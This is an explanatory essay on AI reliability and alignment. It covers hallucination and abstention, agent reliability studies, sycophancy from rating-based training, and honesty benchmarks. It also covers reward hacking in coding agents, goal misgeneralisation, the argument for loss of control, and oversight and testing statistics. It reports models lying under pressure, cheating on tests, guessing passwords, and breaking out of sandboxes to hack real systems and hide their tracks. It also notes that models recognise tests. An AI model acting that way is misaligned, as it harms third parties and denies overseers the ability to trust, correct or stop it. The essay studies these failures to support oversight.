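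A very capable model can still guess often. On this benchmark, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets more questions right than GPT-6.2 Astra. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, because a program that answered "I don't know" every time would have a rate of zero. In September, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a public ranking, was 1 percent, from a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

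Which model does best depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. The next table applies different penalties to the published October figures, per 100 questions. The numbers of right and wrong answers for Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from its guessing rate and its score with a one-point penalty. All figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
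|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Opus scores highest when there is no penalty for wrong answers. Carbon scores highest with a penalty of 1 or 3, and Argon with a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90 percent confidence. The models might have answered differently if their instructions had stated these penalties, which is one reason to state them.

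Developers seem able to change how readily a model guesses without changing its accuracy much. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate of OpenAI's best model fell from 92 to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The drop fits the argument about scoring, though the figures don't show what OpenAI changed. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

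These results come from hard questions answered without access to sources, so they don't show how often the same models mislead someone who asks an ordinary question with web search on.

### Abstaining and looking things up

Abstaining works well only if a model withholds its wrong answers and gives its right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that this is difficult. They say models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't.

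Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to reject.

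Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong. To reduce the error rate to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. On 1,000 questions, that is 390 of the 750 right answers.

A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a model assigns more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The simulated model scored 0.71, and the studies of real models that Yona and colleagues reviewed mostly report scores between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would lose about 28 percent of its right answers. The loss drops below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher.

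Gemini 4 Argon's results are more encouraging. Excluding partially correct answers, about 96 percent of the answers it gave were right (48 out of 50). But it answered 10 fewer questions correctly per 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon, and the published figures don't show how many right answers it withheld.

Yona and colleagues would rather have models express doubt than decline to answer. A model could give its best answer and add that it is unsure, provided that the wording matches how consistently it answers. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am unsure" that it might well give a different one. DeepSeek-V3 would have added a warning to each of the three birthdays it gave. This would make answers more honest but not more accurate, and it would not flag errors that a model repeats every time. Users would also still have to decide what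 to do with a dose that the model was unsure about.

Another remedy is retrieval, in which the software searches the web or a company's files and adds the results to the text from which the model writes its answer. This helps most with rare facts, where the model's memory is weakest. But the model must still determine when to search and whether to follow a source that contradicts its memory. A model that can't detect its own uncertainty may search for facts it already has right and fail to search when it needs to. Searching well also takes background knowledge. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

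Retrieval also makes the answer depend on the source. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that finds an out-of-date procedure and presents it as current. A technician follows it, and the repair is wrong even though the search found a real document and the language model summarised it correctly.

### Errors over many steps

An agent has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot because it works through many steps. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To complete 90 percent of 100-step tasks without an error, it could make only about one error in every 950 steps.

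This calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, which underestimates an agent that can notice a failed command and try another. Errors also tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so more of the other tasks have none. The 37 percent figure is better read as a warning about long tasks than as a forecast for any particular agent.

If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success each time it attempts a task, it will succeed on eight out of eight attempts only 43 percent of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). Another agent could have the same 90 percent average because it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. That agent would succeed eight times out of eight on 90 percent of its tasks, and because its failures are predictable, its owner could learn which tasks not to give it.

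### A study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure such differences. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in total.

| Dimension | Question | How the team tested it |
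|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Asked it to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How serious are its failures? | Used a language model to find broken rules and grade the harm |

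Consistency of results is measured with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its results are perfectly consistent. That agent isn't reliable, so the score is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

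Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Such mistakes distort measures of confidence as well as accuracy, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

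Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Every model often failed at tasks it was capable of completing. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

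Most models still worked well when researchers made their tools fail, but many did worse when only the wording of a request changed. A customer should get the same service whether they write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", but with some of these agents they might not.

Other measures improved more. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most common violations on τ-bench involved money, such as wrong charges or refunds, and serious violations were rare.

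Unlike Leveson, Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as part of reliability, but they leave it out of their overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still have a good average.

Calibration and rule-keeping did improve, so the study supports a narrower conclusion than "more capable models are no more reliable". The overall score also depends on which measures the team chose to average. On two of the three robustness measures, most models were already close to the maximum, so that part of the score had little room to rise. The evidence on consistency is stronger, but it comes from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and each benchmark used only one way of connecting the models to their tools.

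The newest models in the study are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research institute Epoch AI tested both of these and four other models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, which shows that top benchmark scores still don't guarantee satisfactory work. Hong tested quality rather than consistency, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have narrowed since the earlier study.

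How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. A programmer can read an agent's code and reject the bad parts, so an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks may be a useful assistant. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same agent could be unacceptable if it worked alone and every failure reached a customer.

### Testing, monitoring and checking

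A benchmark tests an agent under conditions chosen in advance. In their September 2026 review, Pan and colleagues adapt older engineering methods to also cover what happens after the test. They say a claim of reliability needs the stated requirements and conditions in Leveson's definition, plus evidence from the exact system that customers will get. If the developer then changes the model, the instructions or the tools, that evidence may no longer apply.

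Their definition of failure covers more than wrong results. An agent fails if it issues the correct refund after opening another customer's file without permission, or if it reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning. They count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and abstains or asks a person, as the pharmacy's assistant B does with dose questions.

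Before release, engineers can list the ways a system might fail and the causes, warning signs and controls for each. They can then speed up testing by stressing the system so that failures appear sooner, as a manufacturer does by running a pump hot. For an AI system, that might mean running far more tasks than usual, corrupting the inputs or making the tools time out. Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability to the four dimensions in the Princeton study. Recoverability covers whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability covers whether they can audit and constrain the system over time.

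Measuring reliability after release requires counting both failures and use. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars from four companies in California dropped out of automatic mode. The companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. For Waymo, one of the four, a simple analysis suggested that the rate was falling. But the events were more irregular than that analysis assumed, and a corrected analysis could not distinguish the trend from no change. Companies seldom publish how many tasks their AI agents attempt, so a list of agent failures in the news can't be turned into a failure rate.

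The remaining remedy is to check each answer before anyone acts on it, and developers often use a second model to do this. If two models each miss 10 percent of errors independently, together they miss only 1 percent, but if they tend to miss the same errors, the combined figure can be as high as 10 percent. Ariane 5's two guidance computers were similarly vulnerable to the same fault. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

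A check is most useful when it brings in new information. For example, a program can run the code a model wrote, open the source it cited, or compare a refund with the customer's receipt. Reading the model's explanation is a weaker check, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A person can check too, but that takes some of the time the system was supposed to save. The technician with the out-of-date procedure was the last person who could have caught the error, and would have had to look up the procedure's date to do so.

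## How a capable system can pursue the wrong goal

A system that gives a wrong dose because it gets the facts wrong has failed at its job. A system can also be very good at something nobody asked it to do. The usual way to separate these cases comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do".

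Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. For example, the assistant might buy apples, thinking the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because buying apples was an attempt to please the employer. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned.

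Another assistant might know about the oranges and buy apples anyway, because the apple seller pays a commission. The employer gets the same bag of fruit from both assistants. Telling the first assistant about the oranges solves the problem, but the second already knows, and more knowledge would only help that assistant find better commissions.

This definition is narrow because it doesn't require the operator's wishes to be good, so an AI could be perfectly aligned with a fraudster. Christiano also calls it extremely imprecise, since it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to software. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system's goal is whatever its developers trained it to achieve. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people don't spend their lives trying to have as many as possible.

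### How training rewards a stand-in

Developers can seldom measure what they want (U), so they measure something that usually goes with it (V). For example, a pharmacy chain wants its customers to be well (U), but it can't observe their health at home, so it asks them to rate each answer from its AI system from one to five stars (V).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is then trained. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' software rates them, and the model is adjusted to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This procedure never uses U, so it encourages an answer with a high V and a low U exactly as much as one that is high on both.

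Suppose the chain trains a new assistant, C, on those star ratings. A customer who has mentioned taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen helps with a sore back. A full answer says that it does, but that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, so the customer should talk to the pharmacist. A shorter answer says that ibuprofen relieves back pain, usually starts working within an hour and is in stock. Customers give the full answer 4.1 stars on average and the short one 4.8, because they don't like being warned.

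At first C leaves the warning out of 1 answer in 100. If each round of training raises the odds of leaving it out by 10 percent, C omits it 54 percent of the time after 50 rounds and 99 percent after 100, though nobody told C to hide warnings. The average rating climbs from 4.1 to 4.8, so a manager who watches that number sees steady improvement, and every sentence C writes passes a fact check. C may well give the right answer if somebody asks it directly whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and more medical training wouldn't bring the warnings back.

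Ratings aren't useless, though. Write V = U + E, where E stands for everything that raises a rating without helping the customer, such as charm or good news. If U and E vary independently across possible answers, each following a bell curve, then choosing answers with a high V also raises U. On average, U's share of the gain is:

variance of U ÷ (variance of U + variance of E)

When E and U vary equally, half of the improvement is real. C's case is worse because E and U aren't independent. Leaving out the warning raises E and lowers U.

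### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered the chatbot. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Goldman (2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

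The update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's assessment is early, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed.

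The checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. The company had partly trained the model on users' approval and then relied on that same approval to check the result, so the check had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI has since promised to hold back a model over its behaviour even when its test results are good.

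### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A flattering answer can contain no false sentences, so an accuracy test can easily miss it. Accuracy tests also don't show whether a model that can answer correctly will do so under pressure to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its statements when it has no reason to mislead.

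Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a different answer would be convenient, for instance because it has to write a press statement for someone. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally, three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them. Accuracy is the match between belief and truth, and honesty is the match between statement and belief, which gives four possible results:

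| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 15% | 15% | No | Yes |
| 15% | 4% | No | No |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the best known, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6 percent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63 percent. GPT-4o lied on 44.5 percent. Models also dodged many questions, which didn't count as lying, and none of the leading models was plainly honest more than 46 percent of the time. The researchers also compared the scores of 27 models with the amount of computing used to train them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Other ways of scoring honesty gave weaker negative correlations, so the safer conclusion is that models trained with more computing knew more but were no more honest.

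The automatic scoring agreed with human labels on 86 percent of 150 sampled examples. A more important limit is that MASK counts only false statements, so Assistant C, which leaves out a true warning, would score as honest. Some of the prompts also ask the model to mislead other people on behalf of whoever gives the instructions. A model that writes a false press statement for its operator is dishonest, but it may be aligned by Christiano's definition.

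The models in that study are now old, but newer models still have the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When an operator instructs it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. But in Anthropic's simulated conversations, it falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models did.

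### Agents that cheat on their tests

The makers of coding agents want working programs, but their automatic scoring checks whether a program passes a set of tests. If a programmer asks for a function that adds 20 percent tax to a price and tests it on £10 and £20, a function that returns £12 and £24 for those prices and nonsense for every other price will pass. An agent can also alter or delete the tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In an example from about a decade ago, an agent trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle back and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

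In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 programming tasks from three large open-source projects, with three attempts at each. Tasks like these often leak their answers, because the people who build them revert a finished project to before a fix and sometimes leave the fix in the stored history. Gui removed the later history and blocked the internet, so there were no answers to find. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The clear exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged search was a sensible part of the task. No model searched for answers on two of the easier tasks, one of which was to fix a malformed email address.

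Gui thinks the models learned to search as a shortcut in earlier exercises that leaked answers, and kept doing it after the leaks were gone. That explanation fits the evidence, but Gui didn't test it by training models with and without leaks. The searching could also be innocent, since a programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug saves everyone time, and Gui doesn't report telling the models that existing fixes were off limits.

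The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter definition. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), cheating means taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI examined did this at least some of the time on tests of hacking skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as minimums because its detector may miss cases. It also says that the label doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

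Anthropic's system card describes how training encouraged a new model to guess passwords. Some exercises opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and a model that guessed a common one could get past the screen and score better than a model that stopped. Anthropic then built a separate test with login screens in other exercises, and every one of its released models tried to guess the credentials every time. Anthropic reviewed its computer-use exercises, found that around half either rewarded some kind of hacking or left an opening for it, and removed those from future training. Its staff had checked the exercises beforehand, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the openings, which shows how a measure that works for a weak system can fail for a stronger one.

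Most attempts at cheating earn nothing. In coding exercises shared by several recent Claude models, Anthropic's detector flagged an attempt in roughly 20 to 28 percent of training runs. In a larger group of exercises, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06 percent of the new model's runs, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. Even rare rewards can matter, because training reinforces whatever earns them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games. Two models never used an exploit. Three others often needed several games to discover one, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

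*Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's tests of the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of a set of impossible coding problems. With an instruction against cheating, the rate fell to 20 percent. A clear instruction should end cheating that comes from a misunderstanding, so some of the cheating apparently did, but much of it didn't.

### A wrong goal from a correct score

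Better scoring would prevent a good deal of reward hacking, but a system can learn the wrong goal even when the score in training is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard demonstration, an experiment with a simple video game called CoinRun.

The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores, so the score measured exactly what the researchers wanted. Throughout training, the coin was at the right end of the level, and the agent became good at reaching it. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

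In the training levels, going right earned the same points as getting the coin, so the score could not show which goal the agent had learned. Going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, and contrast it with an ordinary failure, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings loses its skill and runs into an enemy. They consider the wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because a skilful agent can use its skill to reach very bad outcomes, while a clumsy one causes only accidents.

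The failure in CoinRun was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin in the changed levels without any reward there.

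These fixes work because somebody already knew that the coin's position mattered. Suppose experts score the pharmacy's assistant B without error during training, but all the practice questions arrive in the daytime. Whenever B passes a dose question to the pharmacist, the customer soon gets a safe answer. B might learn to get customers a safe answer, or it might only learn to pass the question on. Both goals lead to the same behavior during the day. If B has only learned to pass questions on, it will also do so at night, when no pharmacist is there to answer. The chain could add night-time questions to the training, but only if it had thought of them.

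Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how something useful can become a goal in itself. An agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

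### Why some people fear losing control

The best-known argument for fearing advanced AI starts from the fact that some things are useful for almost any purpose. For a system that makes plans over months or years, money, computing power, passwords and information would help with nearly any goal, and so would staying switched on. If such a system has a 90 percent chance of succeeding when left alone, but there is a 20 percent chance that people switch it off before it finishes, its overall chance of success is 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9). Preventing the shutdown would raise that chance back to 90 percent.

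That calculation doesn't depend on what the goal is, and it doesn't require the system to fear death or dislike people. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano gives the stock example of an AI whose long-run goal is a large number of paperclips, while people want human flourishing. The AI and people would both have uses for the same factories.

The argument needs two more premises to conclude that disaster is possible. One is that the system's goal is wrong, either because the score was wrong or because the system learned something else from a correct one. If the goal were what people wanted, including being able to stop the system, they could use the extra resources it gained. The other is that the system is capable enough to get its way when people resist. Companies also have reason to collect money and avoid being closed down, but laws and competitors mostly keep them in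 check. Langosco and colleagues outline the argument, crediting Omohundro (2008) and Turner and colleagues (2021), and conclude that highly advanced systems of this kind could leave humanity without power over its future. Some people consider human extinction a possible outcome.

"Almost any goal" leaves exceptions. A system whose task ends in three seconds has little use for money, and one that gives high priority to obeying a stop command has no reason to resist it. But a mistake about a very capable system might be impossible to correct, so people who accept the argument want to settle the matter before such a system exists.

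The behavior of a group of AI agents in July 2026 resembles part of this argument. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on isolated computers, with safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents found ways onto the internet, left messages for one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, reported that experts saw the incident as a wake-up call, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that US lawmakers cited it as evidence that AI can evade human control.

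According to OpenAI, a main cause was reward hacking, in which agents looked online for the answers to their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, much as the game agent collected keys.

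In many cases the agents had found the right answer days earlier. They kept going because they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so continuing the break-in couldn't have raised their scores. The incident is good evidence that agents will gather access as a means to an end. But their goal was a test score, which is very different from the lasting ambitions that the argument for loss of control assumes.

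### Objections to the argument

Many people object to the word "goal". Software has no wishes, they point out, so anyone who says that an AI wants something has mistaken a calculation for a mind. Langosco and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a goal through behaviour. They take a record of what a system did in new surroundings, written τ (the Greek letter tau), and compare two explanations of it. One treats the system as an agent whose actions serve some reward. The other treats it as a device that follows a rule without aiming at anything. A system has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average:

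p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

A system has a goal, in this sense, when its recorded behavior is more probable if it was pursuing something than if it wasn't. By this standard, a chess program has the goal of checkmate, whether or not it has a mind.

The definition answers the complaint about minds, but the same behaviour can fit several goals. The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of each level. The researchers needed further experiments to decide between these, and the results favoured moving right. Such experiments are far harder to run on a language model that works on the open internet than in a small game. Arguing that people could lose control of an AI system also requires predicting what the system would do with powers it has never had. If a goal is just a summary of past behaviour, it may be a poor guide to what the system would do then.

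A second objection is that present systems have no stable long-term aims. Anthropic examined four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The exercises should have had no internet connection, but somebody had set them up wrongly. Anthropic found that the models were reckless and too ready to believe the real internet was a simulation, but it found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise. One model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. OpenAI similarly reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident got in each other's way. Both companies were assessing their own products, and the independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

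People who fear loss of control reply that an AI with a short-term aim can still do a lot of damage. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted from about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When the researchers replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when they gave it unmistakable proof. The reply is convincing about the damage, but it supports a fear of reckless agents, and it is still a prediction that systems will go on to have plans of their own. People also dispute whether such behaviour comes from a consistent aim at all.

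Others accept that the danger is real but expect ordinary engineering to remove it, as moving a few coins did in CoinRun. Some recent results support them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will attack targets without permission. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol.

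But some flags remained, and a test built around a known failure is weak evidence about failures that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as what happened. It has since recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet.

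## Why people want to be able to inspect, correct and stop AI systems

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts 10,000 test questions to its AI assistant, and a panel of pharmacists finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. The managers might fairly ask why anybody still needs to supervise it. That depends on what they take the result to mean, because people use a clean record to support four different claims:

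- Nobody saw a failure.
- The assistant passed the test.
- The assistant will not fail in use.
- The assistant cannot fail.

The record shows only that the pharmacists saw no failures of the kinds they were looking for. If they checked only whether each sentence was true, they would have recorded no failures for assistant C either, even though it learned to leave out warnings.

Somebody has to choose the standard that decides whether the assistant passed. A chain that tolerates ten mistakes in 10,000 questions would pass an assistant that made six, but a chain that requires some night-time questions would not pass an assistant that had been asked only daytime questions, even if it had answered all 10,000 correctly.

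Saying that the assistant will not fail in use is a prediction, and the managers need some statistics to judge it.

### The rule of three

If an assistant fails on a share p of questions, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n

A system that fails on 0.03 percent of questions has about a 5 percent chance of answering 10,000 without a failure, and a system with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. If a system answers all 10,000 without a failure, statisticians therefore call 0.03 percent the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate. For n tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

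A rate of 0.03 percent sounds tiny. But if people use the assistant a million times a day, it allows 300 failures daily, or about 110,000 a year. Lower rates are quite compatible with a clean run and still produce failures:

| True failure rate | Chance of 10,000 clean tests | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 5% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 90% | 10 |
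| 0.0001% | 99% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. It can mislead if a developer tests many versions and reports only the best. If 20 versions each fail 0.03 percent of the time, about one should pass every test by luck, and the developer may well release that one.

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one failure a day, at a million uses a day, would take about 3 million tests without a failure. If there is one failure in 10,000 tests, the bound rises to about 0.047 percent. Under the rule, giving a wrong closing time also counts the same as giving a dangerous dose.

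Showing that failure is impossible would mean testing every possible input. An engineer can test both positions of a switch, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the assistant will answer the same question correctly next time, because the software picks words partly by chance.

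### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the chain made its 10,000 questions by rewording 100 basic ones, and the assistant treats every wording alike, the chain has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound rises to 3 percent. Real use also changes after the test, for instance when a new drug goes on sale.

A system that can recognise a test causes a worse problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which repeating the official test would not have revealed.

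Volkswagen designed its software to do this. A language model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and in Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude models correctly stated that they were in a simulation. If the pharmacy's assistant recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those only because they are tests, only the other 5,000 are evidence about ordinary use, so the bound doubles to 0.06 percent. If it recognises all of them, the clean record sets no bound.

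People want to inspect an AI system to find out whether it gave good answers for reasons that will still hold outside the test. They want to be able to correct and stop it in case their conclusion is wrong.

### What oversight consists of

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. In practice, oversight relies on records, review, limited permissions, correction and shutdown. Suppose the pharmacy chain has an agent that orders stock and issues refunds.

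Records show which files the agent opened, what it ordered and whom it paid. If a customer complains about a missing refund, staff can use the records to find the cause and check whether other customers have the same problem. Records don't prevent problems by themselves, and they are useful only if the agent can't alter them. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had at times tried to cover their tracks.

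Review means that a person or a program examines what the agent does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives the purpose as detecting mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved, so that a person or an automatic safeguard can step in. A review before an action takes effect can prevent harm, while a later one can only limit it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now commonly use a language model as the reviewer. The model reads the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes down as it works, or both.

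Limited permissions restrict what the agent can do, even if nobody notices or understands the problem. If the agent can't issue a refund above £100, neither a misread decimal point nor a wrong goal can make it lose £10,000 on one refund. This makes limited permissions especially useful when people can't tell what goal a system is pursuing. But a limit on each refund doesn't prevent 100 wrong refunds of £100, so the chain would need a daily limit too.

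Correction means fixing the cause of a failure by changing the agent's instructions, tools or model. Staff may also need to reverse what the agent has already done. If they restart the agent without correcting it, they can expect the same failure again.

Shutdown limits the damage while people work out what went wrong. It depends on the system's cooperation more than any other part of oversight, since a capable system might resist being switched off. Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving patients' records between two databases may leave some of them in neither, so designers need to give it a safe state to stop in, like that of a fail-safe railway signal. Shutdown also doesn't undo what a system has already done, so switching off Mythos 5 would not have removed its harmful software from the outside systems that had installed it.

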